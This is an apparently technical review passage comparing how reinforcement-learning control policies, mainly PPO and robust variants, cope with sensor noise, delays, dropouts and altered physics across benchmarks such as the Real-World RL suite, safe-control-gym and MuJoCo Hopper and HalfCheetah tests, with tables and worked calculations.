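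The choice of algorithm also mattered. TNPG scored 916 on the noisy, delayed balancing task and TRPO scored 606, although TRPO is essentially TNPG with an extra check on each update. Reward-weighted regression was one of the best algorithms on the original balancing task, scoring 4,862, but did no better than a random policy on any of the three variants, so its failure probably had more to do with training a recurrent network than with noise or delay. Relative entropy policy search, by contrast, scored 898 without velocities and 702 with changing physics, but only 100 with noise and delay, the same as a random policy.

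Every agent faced noise and delay together, so these scores don't separate their effects. The exception is the random policy, which ignores its observations, so noise can't affect it and any change in its score must come from the delay. On cart-pole balancing, it lasted about 7.7 steps without the delay and 10.1 with it, presumably because the delay kept the motor idle for the first three steps, while the pole was still almost upright.

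### Separate settings in the Real-World RL suite

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind released the Real-World RL suite with their paper *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The suite lets users set noise, delay, dropped values and stuck sensors independently. The researchers tested agents on cart-pole swing-up and on walking tasks with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid.

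Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran two algorithms, D4PG (distributed distributional deterministic policy gradient) and DMPO (distributional maximum a posteriori policy optimization). Both learn from a store of past experience, whereas PPO uses only data from the current policy. They considered adding PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), but decided that the extra insight would not justify the environmental impact of thousands more runs. Their appendix includes code for training PPO on cart-pole with a 20-step action delay, but no result.

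Unlike the noise in Rodić's test of standard PPO, the disturbance was present during training. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, with five seeds per setting, and its score is the mean over the last 100 training episodes. In the one test of finished policies, the group changed the physics after training D4PG, and in many cases the policy failed completely.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested noise and delay separately, with noise levels up to $\sigma = 2.3$ and delays up to 20 steps, and plotted the results without tabulating them. With noise of 0.1 or a delay of three steps, the agents still performed close to their best. Performance fell quickly as delays grew, and D4PG performed poorly with a delay of nine steps or observation noise of 1.0.

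Delaying the actions had about the same effect as delaying the observations, as expected for policies without memory, for which only the total delay matters. Delaying the *reward* was much less harmful. Except on the humanoid, a clear loss in performance appeared only at a delay of about 100 steps. A late reward makes it harder to learn which action led to it, but the policy still receives observations and acts on time.

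The suite also covers two common sensor faults. A dropped value becomes zero for a set number of steps, while a stuck sensor repeats its last value. Both lowered performance considerably, but stuck sensors were less harmful at low levels, probably because a reading from a few steps ago is usually closer to the true value than zero is.

In another test, the group added up to 100 inputs containing only random numbers. On every task except the humanoid, the agents learned to ignore them and reached their normal performance, sometimes a little more slowly. The agents could ignore these inputs because they carried no useful information, whereas ignoring a noisy pole angle would also discard information about the pole.

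### The combined settings

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also combined the disturbances at three levels of difficulty:

| Disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Noise on actions and on observations (σ) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance and length of a dropped value | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
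| Chance and length of a stuck value | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Steps for which each action lasts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Extra random inputs | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Cart-pole: range of pole lengths (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

The walking tasks varied a different physical property, such as thigh length. The next table gives the mean scores of D4PG, then DMPO.

| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
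|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Quadruped | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

The group calls the easy combination "surprisingly difficult" because each part of it was nearly harmless alone. The result is less surprising if small losses compound. At the easy level, each action lasts only one step and so is not repeated, which leaves nine active disturbances. If each left 95% of the performance and the losses multiplied, $0.95^9$, or 63%, would remain. D4PG kept 56% on cart-pole and 52% on the walker, not far below that estimate.

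At the easy level, the action and observation delays add up to six steps, the same as a single delay at the medium level. At the hard level, they total 18 steps, close to the longest delay the group tried.

At the higher levels, the share of missing values is much larger than the dropout percentage. A reading with a 10% chance of dropping out at each working step works for nine steps on average and then reads zero for ten, so it is missing more than half the time. At the easy level, it is missing about 1% of the time.

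The humanoid's score fell by more than the multiplication above would give. D4PG kept only 11% of its score at the easy level, and DMPO learned almost nothing. The humanoid also had to learn with joint damping of 0.6 to 0.8, compared with a listed default of 0.1, so noise and delay may not be the main cause. Stability probably matters too. The quadruped has more inputs than the humanoid (78 compared with 67), but it stands on four legs and kept 79% of its D4PG score. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made agents repeat each action for several steps, the quadruped was again the least affected, which they attributed to its natural stability.

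### Disturbance shapes on a cart-pole

PPO first appears in these benchmarks in 2022, with safe-control-gym, a simulator from the University of Toronto. The workshop paper *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) uses the simulator to compare PPO with three other algorithms on a cart-pole whose motor can push with any force within a range. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), an earlier write-up of the experiments, gives some of the sizes that the workshop paper leaves out.

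PPO and SAC were trained without disturbances. The other two algorithms are meant to produce robust policies. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to push the system off balance. RAP extends this method with a population of adversaries, so that the policy does not adapt to just one.

Glossop and colleagues then froze the policies and disturbed the four observations, the force on the cart (the action), or the dynamics, by pushing the top of the pole. Each disturbance had one of five shapes. White noise changes randomly at every control step. A step is a constant offset that begins two control steps into the episode and stays, and an impulse lasts only two control steps. A sawtooth wave climbs steadily and drops back instantly, while a triangle wave climbs and descends at the same rate.

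| Shape | Push on the pole | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | steady decline, little difference between algorithms | RAP slightly ahead | PPO ahead at high levels |
| Step | RARL marginally ahead | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons | PPO best overall |
| Impulse | PPO best | PPO, SAC and RARL withstand more than RAP | hardly any effect on any algorithm |
| Sawtooth | RARL ahead at low levels | PPO best | all fall quickly to zero |
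| Triangle | as sawtooth, SAC slightly worse | as sawtooth | all fall to zero even earlier |

PPO has the best record overall, as Glossop concludes in the write-up. The smaller differences deserve little weight because the paper and the write-up conflict on some of them. Under white noise on the actions, RAP performs best in the paper, but RARL does in the write-up. Under a step push on the pole, RARL performs best in the paper, but PPO does in the write-up.

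The scoring also complicates the rankings. At every control step $i$, the policy earns $e^{-J_i}$, where the cost $J_i$ grows with the distance from the target position and with the force used. The score is the average over the steps that the policy *survived*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j} e^{-J_i}$$

Here $N = 25$ is the number of test episodes and $L_j$ is the length of episode $j$, at most 250 steps. A policy that earns 0.5 per step for 50 steps while it recovers from a shove, then 1.0 per step for the remaining 200, scores 0.90. A policy that earns 0.95 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.95. If each episode's total reward were divided by 250 instead of $L_j$, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.08.

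Glossop reports that this happened with SAC, which scored slightly higher than the other algorithms under large step disturbances because it failed early. In a replay with a step of 4.5 newtons on the actions, PPO balanced the pole but SAC did not. The score can also understate performance. Under the sawtooth wave on the actions, SAC kept the pole up but lost points for taking a long time to steady it. The curves are therefore hard to compare with the CartPole returns in Rodić's thesis, where every lost step lowers the score.

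### Are action disturbances easier to tolerate?

Glossop and colleagues report that the policies were more robust to disturbances in the actions than in the observations or dynamics. Action and observation disturbances are difficult to compare, however, because the former are in newtons and the latter are in metres, radians and their rates of change. For example, the replays under white noise used a standard deviation of 4.0 for the actions and 0.15 for the observations, and neither is meaningfully larger. The group also chose each range by hand, from levels at which most agents succeeded to levels at which all of them failed, so every performance curve was bound to fall somewhere in its range.

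A conversion between the units does exist, but it depends on the policy. Take a simplified policy that pushes the cart with a force of $k$ newtons for every radian of lean. If the angle sensor has an error $e$, the force is

$$F = k(\theta + e) = k\theta + ke$$

A sensor error of $e$ radians has the same effect on the cart as an extra push of $ke$ newtons with a perfect sensor. If $k$ were 40, an error of 0.1 radians would equal a push of 4 newtons. A policy with a larger $k$ corrects a real lean more forcefully, but it also amplifies sensor errors more. A fair comparison of sensor errors and physical pushes would therefore require measuring how strongly each trained network responds to its inputs.

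How long an error lasts seems to affect robustness more than whether it is in the observations or the actions. Glossop and colleagues found similarly good robustness to white noise in either place. Robustness was clearly poor when sawtooth and triangle waves disturbed the observations, because these errors build up over many steps and do not cancel from one reading to the next. A two-step impulse in the observations had almost no effect even at very high values, but a strong two-step push on the cart knocked the pole over. A false reading, however extreme, can only make the policy push as hard as its motor allows, and the readings are correct again after two steps. The injected force may have no such limit, and one of the replays used an impulse of 110 newtons.

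The Real-World RL suite offers some support for the original claim. D4PG was less sensitive to action noise than to most other disturbances, except on the humanoid. But that comparison has the same problem with units, and D4PG had trained with the noise.

### Why the robust methods did little better

RARL and RAP performed about as well as PPO, which had no adversarial training. The paper's supplementary experiments, which measure position error and so avoid the survival-time problem, partly explain why. RARL, which had trained against pushes on the pole, did slightly better than PPO under strong pushes of that kind. RAP, which had trained against disturbed actions, coped better with noisy actions. On a simulated quadrotor following a circle, each method again beat PPO only against the disturbance it had trained with. Glossop and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may not generalize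 well to other disturbances.

Other methods did better than the paper's main conclusion implies. PPO with *domain randomization*, which varies physical properties such as the pole's length and mass during training, was the most robust overall in the supplementary cart-pole tests. Under observation noise, worst-case policy gradients (WCPG), which optimizes the average result of the worst episodes rather than of all episodes, did even better. Neither advantage carried over to the quadrotor, where randomized PPO did not reach ordinary PPO's low error in training and WCPG did worse than most of the other methods.

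The range of randomization matters too. Under default cart-pole conditions, ordinary PPO had an error of 0.179, compared with 0.148 with a narrow range of randomized physics and 0.276 with a wide one. The difference between the first two results is well within their spread, but the wide range clearly worsened performance.

Glossop also tested PPO with a safety layer, which corrects actions that would break a limit. This version performed poorly even without disturbances. The cart-pole task had limits on both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the layer could handle only one limit at a time.

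### When training with noise made PPO worse

In their 2022 experiments, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP for a million steps with various levels of white noise, then tested each policy at various noise levels. The most puzzling result was that the policies trained without noise were almost always the best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise in the observations reduced the score to nearly zero.

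This conflicts with results from the other benchmarks. On Duan and colleagues' cart-pole task, TNPG earned 92% of the maximum score while learning with both noise and delay. The agents in the Real-World RL suite performed close to their best after training with observation noise of 0.1, and Rodić's policies trained with noise did better than standard PPO on Highway-env.

Glossop suggests that the network may lack the capacity to learn the behaviour of both the cart-pole and the noise. The group's own results count against this, because PPO policies trained without noise still balanced the pole when their observations were moderately noisy. A network could therefore represent a workable policy for the noisy task, but training with noise did not produce one. The problem is more likely to lie in the learning process, perhaps in settings that suited only the clean task. More training might also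 have helped, but the group tried this only for PPO with noisy pushes on the pole, where the noise-trained policies were still worse than the policy trained without noise after two million steps.

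## Noise and delay in simulated locomotion

Recent tests of noise and delay use two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Both have more motors and joints than cart-pole, which has one motor and four observed variables, and their feet repeatedly strike the ground. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, with 17 observed variables and six motors. Hopper, the one-legged robot in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 11 observed variables and three motors. Both tasks reward forward movement, and episodes last at most 1,000 control steps.

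A fall has different consequences in HalfCheetah and Hopper. A HalfCheetah episode always runs for 1,000 steps. A stumble slows the robot, but it can recover, and some policies even move it forward on its back. A Hopper episode ends as soon as the torso leans more than 0.2 radians or drops too low. Hopper also gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays up, so a fall means losing all the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps.

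A small risk of falling is therefore very expensive on Hopper. If a disturbance gives the robot a constant chance $h$ of falling at each step, the average episode lasts

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^{1000}}{h}$$

steps. A chance of 0.1% per step gives an average of 632 steps, and a chance of 0.5% gives 199. In the second case Hopper loses about 80% of its return, even if it hops at full speed until it falls. HalfCheetah would have to run at about a fifth of its normal speed to lose as much.

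### PPO on HalfCheetah

For their Robust-Gymnasium benchmark, Gu and colleagues trained standard PPO on HalfCheetah for about 3 million steps, with three seeds. They then added Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions. For these tests they give the levels, 0.10 and 0.15, as standard deviations, so the confusion with variance elsewhere in their description does not arise. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns of the frozen policies and calculate the losses:

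| Test-time noise | Level | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,751 | – |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34.1% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 46.6% |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84.3% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89.3% |

HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most about 0.6 for motor effort. A return of 5,751 therefore means an average speed of roughly 6 metres per second. With observation noise of 0.10, the robot moved at about 1 metre per second. The episodes do not end early, so none of this loss comes from shortened episodes.

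In Rodić's CartPole test, standard PPO lost two thirds of its return at a noise level of 0.5. On HalfCheetah, the loss was larger at a noise level of only 0.10. An error of 0.10 radians is 5.7 degrees for both a pole and a leg joint, but the HalfCheetah agent has to coordinate six joints using readings that are all wrong at once.

There are no measurements between zero noise and 0.10, where most of the fall in the observation curve occurred. Joining the three measured points with straight lines gives an AUDC of 0.43 for observation noise. However, if the return never rises as noise grows, the true score could be anywhere from 0.14 (an immediate collapse) to 0.72 (a collapse just before 0.10). For action noise, the straight-line score is 0.75 and the possible range is 0.62 to 0.89. Tests at 0.02 and 0.05 would have been more useful than the one at 0.15, because PPO had already lost most of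 its return by then.

Gu and colleagues also trained policies with noise and tested them under the same noise. Return still fell as the noise grew, but less steeply than for policies trained without it. Glossop and colleagues found the opposite on their cart-pole, where training with observation noise reduced PPO's score to nearly zero. The HalfCheetah policies had about three times as much training, which may have helped. It may also have helped that HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so even a policy that runs badly collects 1,000 steps of experience per episode, whereas a cart-pole episode ends when the pole falls. In this comparison, each noise-trained policy was tested at the noise level it trained with, so the results do not show how well these policies run with clean sensors.

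### Why noisy readings cost more than noisy motors

At equal noise levels, the observation losses are about twice the action losses or more. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances. As on the cart-pole, the effect of a sensor error depends on how strongly the policy responds to it, and on HalfCheetah the errors in many readings combine. Suppose each motor command is a weighted sum of the 17 readings, with weights $K_j$. Independent errors of size $\sigma$ in the readings then produce an error in the command with standard deviation

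$$\sigma_{\text{command}} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{17} K_j^2}$$

If every weight is 0.24, noise of 0.10 on the readings disturbs the command about as much as noise of 0.10 added directly to it. Raising every weight to 1 multiplies the noise on the readings by 4.1, which gives the command an error of 0.41, far more than the action noise in the test.

The motors' limits may also protect the policy from action noise. A motor already at full torque cannot push harder, so an error in that direction has no effect. Whether the limits protect against errors in the other direction depends on whether the noise is applied before or after the command is clipped to the motor's range. In one of their Hopper tests, Chen and colleagues subtract up to 0.20 from the command before clipping. If the policy outputs 1.5 for a motor with a limit of 1, the motor still delivers full torque, because the reduced command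 is at least 1.3. In another test, they apply a change opposing the action after clipping, which reduces the torque.

### Noise in the reward

In two more rows of the table by Wibowo and colleagues, PPO seems to benefit from noise. Its return is 6,812 with reward noise of 0.10, a gain of 18.4%, and 6,351 with reward noise of 0.15, a gain of 10.4%. These figures do not belong on the same degradation curve, because reward noise can affect a policy only while it is learning. Gu and colleagues therefore added it during training and tested the resulting policies without noise.

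The observation and action rows measure how one set of policies performs under worse conditions. The reward rows compare separately trained policies in perfect conditions to test whether noisy rewards impair learning. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark and apply reward noise only during training.

Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance in ideal conditions. For reward noise of this size, that is hard to believe. The clean policy earned about 5.75 per step, so an error of 0.10 is less than 2% of the reward. PPO also learns from sums of rewards over many steps, in which much of the noise cancels. With their discount factor of 0.99, which makes each later reward count 1% less than the one before, the noise in such a sum has a standard deviation of

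$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{1-0.99^2}} \approx 0.71$$

compared with a total of about 575. The noise is more significant early in training, when rewards are small, and it could conceivably send learning down a different path. But with three seeds, ordinary variation between training runs is a simpler explanation for the gain. There is also some doubt about the noise levels, because Gu and colleagues' description of the training runs gives the higher level as 0.5 in one sentence and 0.15 in the next.

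### Occasional and deliberate errors on Ant

Gu and colleagues also tested PPO with occasional disturbances on Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot. Observation disturbances of 0.15 lowered the return more when they came every 50 steps than every 100. Action disturbances every 50 steps lowered it more as their size rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.1. The observation result is plausible, but the effect of the 0.01 action disturbance is less so, because that disturbance changes the torque by about 1% of a motor's maximum on 2% of the steps. Differences between training runs could easily be larger than the effect.

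In another Ant experiment, a large language model (LLM) acted as the adversary. It received the robot's state and the current and previous rewards, with instructions to disturb the state if the reward had risen, and returned a falsified state for the policy to act on. With noise levels limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, PPO lost more return than it did under uniform noise from the same range. That uniform noise is an unusual baseline because it is never negative, so it adds a constant bias of 0.5 to every reading.

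### The Hopper grid

Chen and colleagues separated noise from delay on Hopper. Standard PPO trained without disturbances, but some of the robust methods trained with altered physics or falsified observations. The group then froze the policies and tested five seeds of each method for 20 episodes per condition. (Their tests on a humanoid and a drawer-opening arm follow a different protocol.) These are the conditions with random noise or delay:

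| Disturbance on Hopper | Setting |
|---|---|
| Absolute observation noise | Gaussian, σ = 0.10 |
| Uniform observation noise | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Relative observation noise | Gaussian, 10% of each variable's normal spread |
| Action noise | Gaussian with σ = 0.10, or uniform from −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Observation delay | 2–4 ms, 4–8 ms or 8–16 ms |
| Fixed action delay | 8 ms, or one control step |
| Varying action delay | 0 or 8 ms, drawn once per episode |

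The three kinds of observation noise do not form a scale from mild to severe. Absolute noise of 0.10 radians on the torso angle is half the lean at which the episode ends. If the torso angle normally has a spread of 0.05 radians, relative noise would be only 0.005 radians, a twentieth as much. For a joint velocity with a spread of 2 radians per second, relative noise would be 0.2 radians per second, twice the absolute level. A policy that relies mainly on angles and one that relies mainly on velocities could therefore rank differently under absolute and relative noise. The grid includes only one level of each kind of noise, so it gives no degradation curve for noise.

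Delay has more levels, from a quarter of a control step to two steps, but the conditions overlap. Observation delay and action delay are interchangeable for a policy without memory, so its score with the 8 ms action delay should fall between its scores with the two longer observation delays, which provides a check on the results. The varying action delay adds almost no new information because, if 0 and 8 ms are equally likely, the expected score is the average of the nominal score and the score with the fixed delay.

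The grid also includes several physical changes and worst-case observation errors of up to 0.02 and 0.05, chosen to change the policy's action as much as possible. In one of the physical changes, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the robot's true state at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for positions and 0.01 for velocities. These values are much smaller than 0.10, but noise in the state moves the robot itself and the policy has to correct it, whereas an error in a reading lasts only until the next reading.

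### The 220-condition average is about physics

The benchmark's most prominent result comes from a much larger grid of 220 conditions on several tasks. Chen and colleagues report that robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points on their normalized scale under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the strongest. The grid contains no observation noise or delay, so these figures don't show how the methods handle either. In 212 of the conditions, the disturbance is a change in gravity, friction, wind, the robot's shape or the strength of its motors. On Hopper, for instance, the mildest level changes gravity by 10% and the strongest by 40%. In the other eight conditions, an adversary interferes with the actions in a maze task.

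Even as a result about physics, the gap overstates what the robust methods add, because it compares their average with that of six standard algorithms, some of which are weaker than those the robust methods build on. One family of methods trains on futures generated by a learned model of the robot. It scores 9.8 points above the standard average but only 2.5 above its own base algorithm, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. This family learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, and cannot try new actions.

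Online methods, which keep interacting with the simulator as PPO does, show clearer gains. Those that change the learning objective scored 5.5 points higher than their base algorithms, and those that train in altered environments scored 6.6 points higher. The intervals for both gains exclude zero.

### Which methods led on Hopper

Two online methods led in the Hopper grid. DR-SAC, which applies domain randomization to the soft actor-critic algorithm, came first under changed physics and under delay. ATLA-SA-PPO came first under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not fully predict where it does best. Each method led in the category it was designed for, physics for DR-SAC and observation errors for ATLA-SA-PPO, but also in one it was not designed for.

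ATLA-SA-PPO combines several additions to PPO. ATLA stands for alternating training with learned adversaries: a second network learns to falsify the observations, and the two networks take turns to improve. The SA (state-adversarial) part adds a penalty on differences between the policy's actions at neighbouring states:

$$\kappa \max_{\hat s \,\in\, B_\epsilon(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

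Here $B_\epsilon(s)$ is the set of states within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two states. The weight $\kappa$ is 0.3 on Hopper. A policy trained with this penalty should amplify sensor errors less. That would explain its lead under observation noise, but its lead under action noise is harder to explain this way.

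Unlike PPO, this method had also been trained with observation errors, some of them similar in size to those in the tests. On Hopper, the adversary could shift each observation by up to 0.075 times its normal spread. The relative noise in the test has a standard deviation of 0.10 on nearly the same scale, so about 55% of the random errors are within the adversary's limit.

The comparison with PPO also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. ATLA-SA-PPO has an LSTM memory that covers 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds on Hopper, and it trained for about 5 million steps compared with PPO's 2 million. Chen and colleagues defend the different budgets on the grounds that the original ATLA experiments used them. Their own learning curves show that PPO was still making meaningful progress between 1 and 2 million steps. Their score is not relative to each policy's nominal return, so a policy that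 hops better to begin with would score higher under noise even if it lost the same percentage. The right control would be a recurrent PPO trained for 5 million steps without an adversary.

The library's attack for the two worst-case observation tests requires a feed-forward network. ATLA-SA-PPO is recurrent, so its scores on those tests may not be comparable with PPO's.

DR-SAC was trained without delay, and its lead under delay has at least two possible explanations. Gravity, body shape and motor strength varied by up to 10% during training, which may have favoured gentler corrections. The underlying algorithm, SAC, may also explain the lead. In the physics tests, Chen and colleagues found that methods like SAC, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on locomotion than methods like PPO.

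### Two-thirds lost to a short delay

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues applied several disturbances to Hopper at once, with ranges adapted from OmniH2O, a system for remotely controlling a humanoid robot. Friction, mass and motor strength varied between episodes, a force of 119 newtons pushed the torso at intervals, the motors had noise of 0.06, and actions arrived one or two steps late. They did not add observation noise. They tested their strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and their strongest offline method, RORL, which trains its policy to respond similarly to neighbouring observations.

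A delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues give this figure for locomotion in general, without linking it to either method. They explain that late actions make a balancing robot fall, whereas a more stable one would only slow down. Under Hopper's rules, the agent then loses steps with each fall.

A simple correction rule shows how so short a delay can upset a policy. Let $x_t$ be an error in the robot's posture, and let the policy remove a fraction $k$ of the error it last observed:

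$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-\delta}$$

Without delay, a policy with $k = 1$ corrects the full error in one step. With a delay of one step, the same policy keeps correcting errors that are already gone, so the error cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow by about 15% per step. A gentler policy with $k = 0.5$ settles in all three cases, but it takes longer to remove an error when there is no delay. Training without delay therefore favors strong corrections, which make a policy prone to oscillation when its actions arrive late.

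The combined disturbances lowered scores more than any single disturbance did, and both methods fell below half their nominal scores. On Hopper, whichever method lost two-thirds of its score to delay alone must have kept no more than a third under the combination. The same pattern appeared on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal, where the group combined altered physics, irregular control timing, sensor noise and a displaced goal. Moving the goal reduced the Pusher score by about a quarter.

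On both Hopper and Pusher, changes to the physics hurt performance more than any other category of disturbance. This ranking depends heavily on how the disturbances were grouped and how widely each was varied. On Hopper, the physics category combines four disturbances, including the push, while delay is only one. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, while the sensor noise was only 12.5% of each variable's spread.

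Training conditions also matter when interpreting the loss from delay. The Hopper policies lost two-thirds of their score when actions were delayed by one or two steps, but they had been trained without delay. In the Real-World RL suite, agents trained with a three-step delay performed close to their best, although the suite used different robots and algorithms.

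## Sensor errors that last: bias, dropout and drift

In most of the tests so far, the simulator drew a new random error at every control step. Real sensors also have errors that last. A gyroscope can be off by the same amount for a whole run, a camera can go dark for several seconds, and a calibration can drift over an afternoon. Independent noise is a milder test because a policy with memory can average much of it away.

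### What averaging removes

If $k$ readings of a constant angle have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and share an offset $b$, their average has a typical (root-mean-square) error of

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ radians and an offset of 0.05, the error falls from 0.112 for one reading to 0.071 for the average of four, but averaging a hundred readings only reduces it to 0.051. Without the offset, averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.01.

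Averaging also works less well when the angle is changing, because old readings describe where the pole used to be. If the angle changes by $v$ per step, the average of the last $k$ readings lags behind by $v(k-1)/2$, and without an offset the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{v^2(k-1)^2}{4}}$$

When a CartPole pole turns at 0.5 radians per second, or 0.01 radians per step, averaging six readings gives the smallest error, 0.048 radians. Averaging 25 gives an error of 0.12 radians, which is worse than using the latest reading alone.

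A better filter uses the pole's velocity and the pushes applied to predict how the pole has moved since each old reading, then corrects the reading for that movement before averaging. A Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for this problem, does this with explicit equations. A recurrent policy would have to learn something equivalent from experience.

### An offset held for a whole episode

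*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) tested both kinds of error on the same policy. A simulated robot pushes a box across a table until the box rests within 0.75 centimetres and 0.17 radians (about 10 degrees) of a target. The policy, a PPO network with an LSTM memory, acts 30 times a second.

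The policy had trained with errors redrawn at every step and with offsets held for the whole episode, both with standard deviations of 0.1 centimetres and 0.02 radians. The researchers then tested it with errors up to 4.5 times as large, running 1,000 episodes for each combination. These are the success rates:

| Offset held for the episode | No per-step noise | 0.1 cm, 0.02 rad | 0.3 cm, 0.06 rad | 0.45 cm, 0.09 rad |
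|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 cm, 0.02 rad | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 cm, 0.06 rad | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.45 cm, 0.09 rad | 84.5% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 90.6% |

The strongest per-step noise alone had almost no effect on the success rate and lengthened the average run from 4.9 to 5.4 seconds. An offset of the same size cut the success rate to 84.5% and lengthened the average run to 9.1 seconds.

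Geometry explains much of the loss. A policy that placed the box exactly where its readings showed the target would succeed only when the offset was within the tolerance. For normally distributed offsets, that is the case in about 95% of episodes at the 0.3-centimetre level and 71% at the 0.45-centimetre level. The measured success rates were 95.7% and 84.5%, so at the higher level the box must sometimes have come to rest on the true target while the readings showed the target somewhere else.

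This may also explain why some per-step noise helped. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that noise gives the policy more varied observations, some of which trigger useful behaviour. Noise could make a box that had appeared to be on target seem slightly off, so the policy keeps nudging it, and each nudge could move it onto the true target. The gain from 84.5% to 91.3% under the largest offset is too large to put down to chance, but the gain from 99.1% to 99.7% without an offset is only six episodes in a thousand and could easily be chance.

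The study tested only this policy under noise, so it does not show how much the memory contributed. The same policy succeeded in 97.3% of 75 runs on a physical robot arm, with a motion-capture system tracking the box.

### Sensors that drop out

According to *MEMBOT* (2025), a preprint on robots with intermittent sensing, most earlier robustness work either assumes that readings always arrive or adds synthetic noise without modelling lasting outages. In *When Sensors Fail* (ICLR 2026), Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues trained PPO under a more structured failure process.

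In their model, each sensor switches at random between working and failed. The sensors also belong to three groups that switch in the same way, as if each group shared a cable. A reading gets through only if both the sensor and its group are working. A working sensor fails with a probability of 1% per step and a working group with a probability of 55%. Either one recovers with a probability of 90% per step. In the long run, the share of time that a sensor delivers a reading is

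$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.01}\times\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.55} \approx 0.61$$

The outages are frequent but very short. A failed group usually recovers at the next step, so the average outage lasts 1.1 steps. If failures had occurred independently at each step, with the same total downtime, the average would have been 1.6 steps. These settings therefore make failures less persistent than independent ones, although the paper's title refers to drift and its abstract to persistent failures. In the Real-World RL suite, dropped values lasted up to ten steps.

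Each missing reading becomes zero, which is the variable's average value after normalization. The policy also receives a flag for each missing reading, so it does not need to infer which sensor has failed.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, for a million steps with eight seeds, both with and without the failures. They compared a feed-forward network with three kinds of memory:

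- A *recurrent network* (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) updates a summary of the past at every step.
- *State-space models* do the same with simpler, mostly linear updates.
- *Transformers* keep a window of recent observations and learn which of them to use at each step.

The researchers report the returns only in plots. When every sensor worked, the feed-forward network often scored highest, since each observation already contained the information it needed. When sensors failed, returns were lower and the ordinary Transformer did best. The researchers attribute this to its ability to skip gaps and use whichever past readings are available. UniTS, a Transformer that processes each variable separately over time, did badly in every setting, so the ordinary Transformer's advantage may depend on processing the variables together. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because only the two Transformers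 were trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting.

### A bound on the lost reward

The paper also proves a limit on how much discounted return a policy loses to failed sensors. For the average loss, the limit is

$$\frac{L_\pi L_Q}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,h_i$$

For each sensor $i$, $p_i$ is the share of time it works and $h_i$ is the average size of its reading, which is also the average error when a zero replaces the reading. $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, and $L_Q$ measures how much the future return depends on each action. The discount factor is $\gamma$. The limit is lower when the policy is smoother or the sensors fail less often.

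This average depends only on total downtime, so ten separate one-step outages count the same as one ten-step outage. Outage length affects a second term, which covers unlucky runs and grows when failures take longer to clear.

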